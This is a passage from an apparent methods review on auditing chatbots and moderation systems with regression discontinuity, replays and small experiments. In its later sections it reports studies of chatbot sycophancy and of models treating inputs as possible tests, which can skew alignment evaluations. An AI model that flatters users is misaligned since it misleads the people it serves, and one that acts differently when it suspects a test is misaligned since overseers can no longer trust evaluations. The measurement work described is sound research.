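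The estimate covers only cases near a border or in a region where the algorithm randomizes, and outcomes near a border must change smoothly with the inputs. The auditor must also be able to run the algorithm on invented inputs, which a company can do but an outsider usually can't. A router that reads the text itself would be harder to study, because the method needs numerical inputs that can change by small amounts.

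## Regression discontinuity at automated thresholds

Many automated systems compute a score and act when it crosses a threshold, which is the simplest case of the borders that Narita and Yata studied. Suppose a chatbot's safety classifier gives every message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system sends messages scoring 0.80 or more to a stricter model. A message scoring 0.95 probably differs a lot from one scoring 0.30, so comparing all the messages sent to each model would be misleading. But a message scoring 0.801 hardly differs from one scoring 0.799, and slightly different wording could have put either on the other side of the threshold. If the refusal rate jumps at 0.80, the change of model is the likely reason.

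A regression discontinuity design estimates the jump in an outcome where a score, called the running variable, crosses a threshold. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced the design in 1960, and *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews the methods researchers have developed for it since.

### Sharp and fuzzy designs

In a sharp design, the score alone decides who gets the treatment. With X as the score and c as the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

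E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c] = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The two limits are the average outcomes as the score approaches c from above and from below. The equation holds if there are cases close to the threshold and the average potential outcomes change smoothly there. In the example, smoothness means that the refusal rate would not jump at 0.80 if one model had answered every message. The analyst cannot match messages on the score, because no message scoring 0.799 goes to the stricter model. Instead, the analyst extends the trend on each side to the threshold.

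In a fuzzy design, crossing the threshold only changes the probability of treatment. For example, a keyword list might also send some low-scoring messages to the stricter model, and some high-scoring messages might stay with the usual model because the stricter one is at capacity.

| Risk score | Sent to the stricter model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 to 0.78 | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.78 to 0.79 | 8.5% | 18.5% |
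| 0.79 to 0.80 | 9.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 70.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.81 to 0.82 | 71.5% | 33.5% |
| 0.82 to 0.83 | 72.5% | 34.5% |

The trends from below reach 10% sent and 20% refused at the threshold. The trends from above reach 70% and 32%. Crossing the threshold therefore acts as an instrument, and the usual ratio gives

(32 − 20) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 20 points

The stricter model raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points for compliers, meaning messages at the threshold whose score decided which model answered. To estimate the effect on the user rather than on the output, the auditor would change the outcome from refusal to whether the user wrote again.

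### Lines and bandwidth

An auditor who simply averaged the three rows on each side would get 15 / 0.63, or 23.8 points, because riskier messages get more refusals whichever model answers. With only the nearest row on each side, the figure is 21.3. The standard solution is local linear regression, which fits a separate straight line on each side by choosing a and b to minimize

Σ K((Xᵢ − c) / h) × [Yᵢ − a − b(Xᵢ − c)]²

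The value of a is the height of the line at the threshold, so the jump is the difference between the two values of a. Only cases within the bandwidth h of the threshold count. K is a weight that usually declines steadily from its highest value at the threshold to zero at a distance of h.

Widening the bandwidth adds cases and makes the estimate less noisy, but a straight line may fit the wider range badly. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend choosing the bandwidth with a formula based on the data, partly because this stops researchers from picking the one that gives the result they like best. The lines still don't fit perfectly, and by their rough calculation an ordinary 95% interval might contain the true effect only about 80% of the time. They advise using an interval that corrects for the poor fit and is wider to allow for errors in the correction. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity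 Designs* (2023) lists free software for choosing the bandwidth and computing the interval.

Regression discontinuity needs a finely graded score. If a log rounds scores to one decimal place and the threshold is 0.8, the line fitted to cases below the threshold must be extrapolated from 0.7 to 0.8 with no data in between. An analyst could instead assume that treatment is as good as random among cases scoring 0.7 and 0.8, but that is much harder to believe.

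### Manipulation and other checks

The main threat to the design is that people may control their scores precisely. If users could see the risk score, a determined user might reword a message until it scored 0.79, and the messages just below the threshold would come from unusually determined people. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) emphasizes that the design remains valid when people can influence their scores, provided that chance also affects them.

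Precise control often leaves too many cases on one side of the threshold. McCrary's density test, from 2008, looks for a jump in the number of cases there. A chat log could fail it for a mundane reason, such as keeping only the last version of each reworded message. Passing the test doesn't prove that the design is valid, so researchers usually add other checks:

- They look for jumps in negative controls, such as how much a user wrote the day before.
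- They look for jumps at false thresholds, such as 0.75, where nothing should happen.
- They drop the cases closest to the threshold, where any manipulation is most likely.
- They repeat the analysis with other bandwidths.

None of these checks can detect a violation of the exclusion restriction, such as a warning that the chatbot shows whenever a message scores 0.80 or more.

### Hidden and deleted comments on Facebook

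The largest study of this kind is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022). It uses data from the summer of 2022, before chatbots became common, and covers 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the United States. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so people saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

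The design is fuzzy because Facebook also removes low-scoring comments that users report and exempts some high-scoring ones. For each thread and each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted later comments and later interventions (comments that Facebook hid or deleted).

| Effect of deletion on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
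| Comments in threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Interventions in those threads | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Interventions against other people in those threads | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| Comments in longer threads | +43.2 | −83.0 to +169.4 |
| Interventions in longer threads | +2.3 | −3.0 to +7.6 |
| First-time offenders' comments and posts, 7 days | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
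| First-time offenders' interventions, 7 days | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First-time offenders' comments and posts, 28 days | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |
| First-time offenders' interventions, 28 days | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

Shorter threads just below the deletion threshold went on to have 27.7 comments and 1.5 interventions on average. Deletion therefore prevented nearly half of the later comments and about 60% of the interventions. Much of the drop in rule-breaking probably came from there being fewer comments, but interventions per 100 comments also fell, from roughly 5.4 to 3.8. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant effect in longer threads, and they suggest this is because people are less likely to notice any one comment there. But the intervals for longer threads include reductions larger than the ones in shorter threads, so deletion may work there too.

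First-time offenders just below the threshold had 0.23 interventions in the next week, so deletion cut the number by about half. By 28 days, the effect on commenting had faded but the effect on interventions remained. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters people from breaking rules but not from commenting. That is plausible, but the study measures only violations that Facebook caught, and some users may have learned to word a threat so that the classifier misses it.

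Repeat offenders were also suspended from posting for a day. Interventions against them fell by 0.28 over 28 days, an estimate that combines the effects of deletion and suspension. They also seemed to comment less, but none of the estimates for commenting is statistically significant.

Hiding had no detectable effect in any of the 24 comparisons. For first-time offenders, the seven-day interval rules out a reduction in interventions even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. Hiding might still work at a higher threshold, on worse comments. Facebook hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so the estimates in the table compare deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone.

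The design passed its checks. The scores didn't bunch at either threshold, users' earlier behavior didn't jump there, and modest changes in bandwidth made little difference to the estimates.

### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

All the Facebook estimates are effects on users. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) also studied how people respond to a system's output, this time on Wikipedia, but they asked whether the response depends on whose work the system has flagged.

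Wikipedia's volunteers review each other's edits and can revert (undo) bad ones. A machine learning system called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. A tool called RCFilters marks edits with colored flags at several thresholds, including "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold in 23 language editions, and counted an edit as reverted if someone else undid it within 48 hours.

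The flags had large effects. On English Wikipedia, the estimated revert rate rose from about 6% to 17% at the lowest of the three thresholds, from 25% to 47% at the middle one and from 73% to 80% at the highest. The effects also differed between groups of editors:

| Threshold | Editors | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
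| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Moderators often treat the lack of an account as a warning sign, so they may scrutinize unregistered editors and overlook similar edits by registered ones. A flag draws attention to edits by either group. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap in revert rates between the two groups shrinks from 18.0 percentage points to 5.7, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret as a gain in fairness.

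They also counted controversial reverts, meaning reverts that a third editor undid. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the controversial share fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the highest one. Moderators therefore seem to make slightly fewer mistakes about flagged edits.

This fairness is limited, because flagged edits by unregistered editors were still reverted more often than unflagged ones, and the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank only because reverts of registered editors rose even more. Among registered editors, a flag at the lowest threshold widened the gap between editors without a user page and those with one from 1.6 points to 10.7. At the highest threshold, flags raised the odds of a revert more for unregistered editors than for registered ones, although bots revert edits at that level in some Wikipedia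 editions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call the overall picture mixed.

Near the threshold, whether an edit is flagged is nearly random, but the editor's status is not. The jump in reverts at the threshold therefore estimates the flag's causal effect within each group, but the difference between the groups' jumps could come from anything else that distinguishes the groups. Moderators also have limited time, so if reviewing flagged edits leads them to skip edits just below the threshold, the jump overstates how many reverts the flags added overall.

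### Scores that change after the treatment

Both studies used a score that the system calculated before it acted. Chat systems may score every message in a conversation. Using the highest of these scores in the analysis can fail, even though it shows whether the conversation ever crossed the threshold. Hait (2026) explains why in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, using hospital alerts based on repeated risk scores.

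The same problem can arise in a chatbot. Suppose a user's first message scores exactly 0.80, which triggers the stricter model. The second message would have scored 0.95, but the stricter model calms the user and it scores only 0.75. The conversation's highest score is 0.80, so it joins the group at the threshold. It is much riskier than the conversations just below the threshold, in which neither message reached 0.80. In one of Hait's examples, alerts lower some later scores and raise others, and a treatment that reduces risk by 4 points appears to increase it by 1 point. The density test doesn't detect the problem because the number of cases doesn't jump at the threshold.

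Using the first score avoids the problem. This makes the design fuzzy, because some people cross the threshold later. Hait shows that this fuzzy design recovers the true effect if early and late treatment work equally well.

A study of X's crowdsourced Community Notes may have a similar weakness. X publishes its scoring code and the ratings, and it can display a note only if its helpfulness score is above 0.4. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below that value to see whether having a note published encourages people to write more. They describe any positive effect as unclear. They used each note's final score because recalculating its score at every moment would have taken far more computing power. But once X displays a note, many more people see it and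 may rate it, so publication could have affected the final score.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses the threshold more loosely. As a check on its main analysis, it compares posts that got a visible note with posts whose notes scored at least 0.35 but never appeared. It detects no change in how much the users who wrote those posts posted afterward.

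### Thresholds in chat systems

Chatbot companies also act on automated scores, but they publish much less about them than X does about Community Notes.

Age prediction is the best documented case. OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). OpenAI's page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system uses signals such as general topics of conversation, times of use and the age of the account. If it predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT adds protections, such as more careful handling of violence and romantic roleplay. Users can see their age category, but the page gives no score or cutoff.

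OpenAI also has safeguards for dangerous requests, and its developer documentation mentions "defined thresholds" for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check can delay or prevent an answer. An OpenAI help page from June 2026 adds that these checks can depend on the account's recent activity as well as the request.

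Most evidence about routing comes from outside OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was testing a feature that sends sensitive or emotional requests to a stricter model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which sends high-risk requests to a less capable model and tells the user.

| Possible threshold | What changes there | What outsiders can see |
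|---|---|---|
| Predicted age | Protections for teenagers | The age category, but not the score or cutoff |
| Biological or cybersecurity risk | Extra checks, delays or withheld answers | Sometimes a notice, but apparently not the score or cutoff |
| Sensitive or emotional content | The model that answers | Sometimes the switch, but apparently not the score or cutoff |
| Usage cap | Access to a model | The user's own message count, and the cap if the company states it |

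The companies presumably keep some of these scores in their own logs. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M can't replace those logs, because they don't come from the companies' own products. The moderation scores in these two datasets would be useful only if crossing a threshold had changed what the system did.

A usage cap is a difficult threshold to study, even though messages are easy to count, because users choose how many to send. If the cap is 10 messages, only people who wanted to continue send an eleventh, so they differ from people who stopped at 10. Users who know the cap can also save their remaining messages for harder questions.

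Age prediction is more promising and could answer the question about the output. Two users with nearly the same score, one just above the threshold and one just below, are alike, but the system treats one as a teenager and the other as an adult. Comparing the responses they get would show the effect of the system's age classification, which a comparison of real teenagers with real adults can't isolate.

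The auditor would need to use the first score that could have moved each account. OpenAI emails users when it moves them to the teenage version, and adults can then prove their age, after which the system stops predicting it. An analysis of only the accounts that stayed in the teenage version would leave out the adults who cared enough to object. The email may also change what people write, so the auditor would have to compare responses to similar messages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* notes that the company adjusts the system during live use, so the same score may mean different things in different months.

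No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied regression discontinuity to a threshold in a chatbot. The obstacle is getting access to the scores and cutoffs rather than doing the statistical analysis.

### Away from the threshold

A regression discontinuity estimate describes cases at the threshold, which may be unusual. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* that it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. Suppose ChatGPT adds protections whenever the predicted chance that a user is under 18 reaches 20%. If the predictions are accurate, four in five users at the threshold are adults. The estimate would describe how the protections affect this ambiguous group, and might be quite wrong for a typical 14-year-old. Wikipedia's three flags, which raised revert rates by about 12, 22 and 7 points, show how much an effect can vary along the same score.

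The estimate also does not predict what would happen if a company moved its threshold a long way, because the cases at the new threshold would be different and people might change their behavior once they knew about it.

The design also can't detect bias in the score itself, because it compares only messages that score close to the threshold, and the bias affects how many messages reach it. Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 harmless messages, and the classifier overrates the risk of B's dialect. It gives 20 of A's messages and 60 of B's a score of 0.80 or more, and the system sends these to the stricter model, which refuses harmless messages 20 percentage points more often than the usual one. A separate analysis for each group finds a 20-point jump in both, which looks like equal treatment. But the system sends 40 more of B's messages than A's to the stricter model, so B gets 8 more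 refusals.

To find such bias, an auditor needs a separate judgment of the cases. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared ORES's predictions with labels from volunteers, who used a tool that hid signs of who had made each edit. They found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors and, much less strongly, against editors without user pages.

This complicates their finding about fairness. If ORES overstates the damage that unregistered editors do, their edits are better on average than registered editors' edits with the same score. Yet moderators reverted them slightly more often after a "likely damaging" flag (50.2% compared with 44.5%). TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that bias in the score would have pushed their main result in the opposite direction. That isn't obvious, because a moderator who checks a flagged edit and finds nothing wrong will leave it alone, which would also make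 the flag's effect smaller for unregistered editors. Volunteers could help settle this by judging edits from both groups near each threshold, again without seeing who made them.

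## How log estimates compare with experiments and replays

Every method so far relies on at least one assumption that researchers can't confirm from the log. To find out how much this matters, they can take a question that a randomized experiment has already answered, set aside the experiment's control group, and see whether ordinary logged data lead to the same answer. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde did this for a job training program. Two much larger comparisons use data from Facebook, and their results seem at first to conflict on how well adjustment works.

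### Advertising trials on Facebook

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) analyzed 663 large advertising trials. In each trial, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the advertisement, and a control group, which saw whatever would have appeared in its place. The trials measured lift, the percentage by which seeing the advertisement raised the chance of an outcome such as a purchase.

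The researchers then imitated an advertiser who had not run a trial by ignoring the control group. Within the test group, they compared people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. They tried propensity score matching and double machine learning, which here is essentially the doubly robust estimator with neural networks as its two models. Double machine learning did better than matching, but neither method did well.

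| Outcome | Median lift in the trials | Median error of the adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 28% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a cart | 19% | 107 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 6% | 62 points |

An error of 62 points could turn a true lift of 6% into an estimated 68%. In the working paper *Close Enough?* (2022), estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the trial results in about three-quarters of 1,673 comparisons. The published figures differ slightly. Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the truth about four times in five, but usually not close enough. Errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

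Gordon and colleagues blame the data rather than the statistical methods. Facebook auctions each chance to show an advertisement. The winner depends on the bids, the quality of each advertisement and the predicted chance that the person will respond, all of which change constantly. The researchers had data on each person's interests, recent activity and past purchases, and even Facebook's first prediction of how the person would respond, but they had no record of each auction. To adjust properly, they would have needed to know what determined whether the advertisement entered an auction, won it and appeared on the screen.

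Gordon and colleagues couldn't test this explanation without the auction data. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, recorded every bid and came close to an experimental result. But auction records might not be enough, because being online during a campaign makes people more likely both to see the advertisement and to buy, and most of the recorded features describe people before the campaign began. Gordon and colleagues' example of helpful randomness is someone who misses an advertisement while hiking with little internet access, but that person is also unlikely to buy anything online.

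### Link sharing on Facebook

Adjustment worked much better in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which studied how much more likely people are to share a web link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so some people would have shared the link anyway.

In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' shares of particular links from randomly chosen users. People shared 0.130% of the links they saw a friend share and 0.019% of the links Facebook hid, so seeing a friend's share made them 6.8 times as likely to share the link. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which people hadn't seen a friend share the link.

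| Recorded differences between users that the estimate adjusts for | How many times as likely to share |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Demographics and general activity | 20.0 |
| The same, plus links shared from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 |
| Demographics and general activity, plus links shared from the same website | 8.8 |
| All of these | 7.4 |
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 |

Most of the bias reduction came from a single well-chosen variable, how often someone had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. Adjusting for it together with the general variables removed 91% of the bias. Adjusting for the full set removed 97%, and the resulting estimate is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

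This success depended on people having a history with the website. When few people had shared links from a website before the study, every adjusted estimate was about as biased as the raw comparison. The same would probably happen with a new chatbot feature, because nobody has a history of using it.

### Which case chat logs resemble

The two results are closer than they look, because their errors are similar in size when effects are expressed as lift. The experiment found that a friend's share had a lift of 579%, and the best adjusted estimate was 644%. That error of 65 percentage points is about as large as the median error for purchases in the advertising study. It is small relative to a lift of 579% but would be more than ten times as large as a lift of 6%.

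The other difference is how people came to receive the treatment. Friends' tastes stay similar for years, so past behavior predicts well who would have shared a link anyway. An advertising system, however, targets people who are likely to respond now. Gordon and colleagues also adjusted for past behavior, including up to a month of earlier purchases, but that may not identify people who are about to buy a sofa.

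A complete chat log contains everything that went into a refusal, apart from chance. Gordon and colleagues had no such record in their advertising study, so an auditor studying refusals by one fixed model with a known input is in a better position than they were. The auditor still has to summarize the text without losing anything that affected whether the model refused.

Other questions about chatbots are much more like those in advertising. A company may use unreleased scores to choose which accounts get memory, which messages go to a stricter model or which users face extra safety checks. Adjusting for the visible conversation would then leave out much of the reason for the choice. Public logs also contain little of the personal history that helped Eckles and Bakshy.

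Log estimates of small effects are also harder to trust. In Kireyev's study, adjustment reduced one model's raw gap from 21 points to 3, so a small remaining error could account for all 3 points, and he had no randomized trial to check the estimate against. I would trust a log estimate of a large effect from a well-understood system much more than one of a few points from a system whose decisions are partly hidden.

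### Replaying a request with another name

All of these comparisons concern effects on people. For the effect on the output, an auditor often has a more direct test, which is to run the model again on a logged input, either changed or unchanged. This is called a replay. A log shows only one of the two potential outcomes in each conversation, but a replay can show how the model responds to the same request with and without an attribute signal. For request x and signals a and b, the auditor estimates

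E[Y(x, a) − Y(x, b)]

by running each version several times and averaging over requests. The two versions differ only in the signal, so differences in what groups ask for can't distort the result.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an early large study of this kind from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real requests to ChatGPT as if the users had different names. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the chatbot is asked to judge, such as a job applicant.

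The main data were 1.1 million first messages in English from ChatGPT subscribers, most of them for 66 common tasks such as writing a story or debugging code. The researchers used only first messages because a different first response could have changed what the user wrote next. They told the model that the user had a name associated with a gender or race, either through a stored memory or Custom Instructions, a profile that users can write. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

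GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses to the same request. It didn't know which response had gone to which group. It had to decide whether giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The measure is

H = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share of pairs that fit it in reverse)

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. One request in the study asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time whatever the user's name, 25% of pairs would have education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another 25% would have the opposite, so H would be zero. If the model chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the shares would be 36% and 16%, and H would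 be 20%. In a case like this, H equals the difference between 60% and 40%, which is the effect of the name on the response.

For gender, H was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on story writing, but it stayed below 1% on every task for the other models. The researchers found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the last main stage of training, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large as in the finished versions.

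The results for gender are more reliable than the results for race because the ratings from the judge, GPT-4o, were closer to human ratings for gender. Their correlation with the average human rating was 0.86 for gender. For comparisons of white users with Asian, Black and Hispanic users, the correlations were 0.75, 0.67 and 0.34, respectively.

For GPT-4o-mini, the rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, although the same tasks tended to have high rates either way. An auditor who tested only one of these sources could misjudge the size of the effect by a factor of about two.

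Swapping names tests only one signal of a user's identity, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses biases related to how different groups write and what they write about. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats at the time, whereas every message has a writing style. Haq and Saldías found that a stated identity and a dialect had opposite effects on refusals, so finding little bias from names doesn't show that there is little racial bias in general.

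### Missing context and retired models

A replay needs the whole input, including hidden instructions, memory, search results and anything returned by other tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well replays work when a company has most of this. They took conversations with one OpenAI model, kept everything up to a chosen user message, and had the next model write the response. After that model's release, they compared its behavior with what the replays had predicted. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

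When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehavior were no better than assuming no change, partly because many of the rates barely moved.

The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a superficial web search and uses it as a calculator. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay setup. They concluded that the setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect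 setup, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

An auditor can use the same check before swapping any names. If replaying the logged inputs unchanged doesn't reproduce the logged refusal rate, either the log is incomplete or the system has changed. Passing doesn't prove the setup is right for every group, so it makes sense to compare the rates within each dialect or location.

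A replay that keeps the earlier conversation fixed and changes the name only before the third response also misses any effect the name had on that response through the first two.

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test whether another name would have changed the model's answer to a logged request. Old requests can still be useful for testing new models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five recent OpenAI models and compared the resulting estimates with the models' real rates of misbehavior. Although the requests were two to three years old, the estimates were off by only a factor of roughly three on average.

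That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but much too rough to measure a gap of a few points between groups. Errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with tool use and long tasks, which hardly occur in WildChat.

### The product and the API

Outside auditors usually run replays through an API, which may not behave like the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Klem and Peters sent the same descriptions of personal conflicts to four chatbots through both the API and the website, and collected 57,000 responses.

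The descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Three of the four measures used cases in which the forum had blamed the writer, and GPT-4o judged whether the chatbot validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's view of the situation. The fourth measure, moral sycophancy, used pairs of descriptions, one from each side of the same conflict. A chatbot counted as sycophantic if it told both people they were in the right.

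| Chatbot | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine all four measures, which hides some larger differences. DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% on the website. The differences mostly persisted when the researchers repeated the website tests and when they set the API's temperature to 0, so random variation in the responses probably doesn't explain them. Hidden instructions on the websites may be responsible, but the study couldn't isolate a cause.

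An auditor can't correct for this by assuming that products are always more sycophantic. Klem and Peters describe an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored almost the same in both. Renault and colleagues also found that Grok and its API version performed differently.

For a name-swapping study, a difference in the overall rate between the API and the product is not necessarily a problem. If the product refuses 5 points more often than the API whatever the user's name, the gap between two names is the same in both. The API gives the wrong gap only if the product's extra instructions or filters change the rate more for one name than for the other. This is quite possible, given how much the choice between memory and Custom Instructions mattered in Eloundou and colleagues' study.

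According to OpenAI, recent models often treat their inputs as possible tests, and this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. But Williams and colleagues found that models did this about as often in replays of real conversations as in ordinary use.

### Combining replay with a small experiment

A replay can show what another model would have written, but not what the user would have thought of it. Jin and Syrgkanis address this by combining three sources: a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and replays of each model on stored inputs. Their setup has five variables:

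- X is the context, meaning everything in the input.
- U is a hidden trait of the user, such as a taste for short summaries.
- A is the model that responds.
- M is the output.
- Y is the user's rating, from 0 to 1.

In the causal graph, U influences both the model (A) and the rating (Y), so it is a confounder. The model influences the rating only through the output (M), so M is a mediator. Once X and A are fixed, U doesn't influence M.

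Let r(x, m) be the average rating that output m gets in context x in the experiment. The theorem says that the value of model a in context x is

q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn from replays of model a on x

Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value. The log doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose that half of all users are generous raters and half are strict. Generous users approve of 90% of short summaries and 80% of long ones. Strict users approve of 50% and 40%, respectively. Model A usually writes short summaries and model B usually writes long ones.

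| Summary | Approval in the experiment | Share of model A's replays | Share of model B's replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 90% | 20% |
| Long | 60% | 10% | 80% |

Model A's value is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60, or 69%, and model B's is 62%. Suppose that in the log, 80% of generous users choose B and 80% of strict users choose A. The logged approval rates would be 57% for A and 74% for B, so B would look much better than A even though its value is lower.

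Comparing outputs of the same kind wouldn't help. In this log, A's short summaries get 58% approval and B's get 82%, only because different people rate them.

The proof takes the problem apart in the same way. Random assignment makes the hidden trait unrelated to the model. Because the trait doesn't affect the output either, each kind of output in the experiment goes to the ordinary mix of users, and r is a fair score for it. The replays then show how often each model produces each output. This requires five assumptions:

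1. The experiment really does assign models at random.
2. Replays produce the same outputs, in the same proportions, as the deployed model would, and the experiment covers those kinds of output.
3. A user with given traits would rate a given output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
4. The user's hidden traits don't affect the output once the input and model are fixed.
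5. The experiment's contexts are typical of the population that the auditor cares about.

The second assumption fails if the auditor replays requests through an API that behaves differently from the product. The fourth assumption limits the method to single responses. The graph also rules out the possibility that people rate an answer higher just because they know a famous model wrote it.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment. For those models, averaging each model's ratings would be enough without any replays if the experiment were large enough. Replay is useful in practice because it lets a rating of one model's short summary help evaluate the other models too. The reasoning seems to extend to a new model whose outputs resemble those in the experiment, though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

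The same combination could connect an audit's two questions. An auditor could replay each request with two different names to see how the outputs change, then use ratings from an experiment to estimate how much worse one set is for users.

### Six ways to use the log

The log can still reduce random error, because it may contain thousands of ratings when the experiment has only a few dozen. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of predicting ratings. In one test, each method recommended one of 20 models for summarizing each news article. The last column of the table shows how far each method's average loss from imperfect recommendations in that test exceeded that of the best method, over 48 settings.

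| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the predictions | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the predictions | None | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Finds a compact description of outputs | Fits the predictions to that description | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Gives a first prediction | Corrects it | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Also decides how much weight the log gets | 4.8% |
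| CVCI-Residual | Gives a first prediction and helps correct it | Adjusts the correction | 24.0% |

Cross-validated causal inference (CVCI) did best on average, but the ranking depended on the size of the experiment. With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 experimental ones, CVCI had a clearly smaller loss than EXP-Only (0.0128 compared with 0.0170). With 200 experimental ratings, EXP-Only was slightly ahead, with a loss of 0.0121, so none of the methods that used the log improved on the experiment alone.

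OBS-Only had the second-best average rank even though it inherits all the confounding in the log. The confounding in the test was therefore probably fairly mild, since the same approach would lead to choosing the wrong model in the invented example.

The ranking of methods changed again in a test on software repairs. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the score depended mostly on qualities such as how small and focused a repair was, but methods that relied on logged ratings did better when the score depended more on whether the repair worked. The compact description kept some information about a repair's size and focus but very little about whether it worked.

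Jin and Syrgkanis used summaries and repairs from real models in these tests, but they simulated several types of user and created both the logs and the experiments by resampling the same stored outputs. The tests can't show which method would work best on a deployed chatbot's log, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized trial.

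## Privacy limits and who can see the data

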